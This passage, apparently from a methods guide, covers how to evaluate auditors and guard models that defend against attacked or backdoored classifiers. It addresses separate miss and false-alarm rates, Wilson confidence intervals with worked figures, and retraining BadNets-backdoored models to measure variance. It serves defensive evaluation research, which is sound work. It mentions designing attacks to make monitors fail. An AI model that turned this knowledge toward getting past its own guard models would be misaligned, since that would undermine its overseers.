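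Researchers should report an auditor's misses and false alarms separately. For a consistency auditor, a miss is an attack that gets through, and a false alarm is a correct answer that the system replaces or refuses, whether the image is clean or attacked. For a guard model, a miss is harmful content it passes, and a false alarm is harmless content it blocks. For both types of auditor, researchers should run attacks designed to cause each kind of error, state the denominator of each error rate, and give the share of alarms expected to be false at a realistic attack rate.

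Finally, every rate needs a measure of uncertainty. Pratap and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which remains sensible when a rate is close to zero or 100%. If none of n attacks succeeds, its upper limit at the 95% level is

3.84 / (n + 3.84).

If an attack fails on all 90 images tested, roughly the number implied by PRISM's CIFAR-10 figures, the upper limit on its success rate is 4.1%. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires about 380 images without a success. If the attack failed on all 9,000 eligible test images, the limit would fall to 0.04%.

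A confidence interval calculated from the test images accounts only for chance in which images were selected. Training the same backdoored classifier again can also change the result. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using the BadNets patch on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy barely changed for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half of them. Researchers should therefore train the backdoored classifier several times and report the spread between runs alongside the confidence interval.
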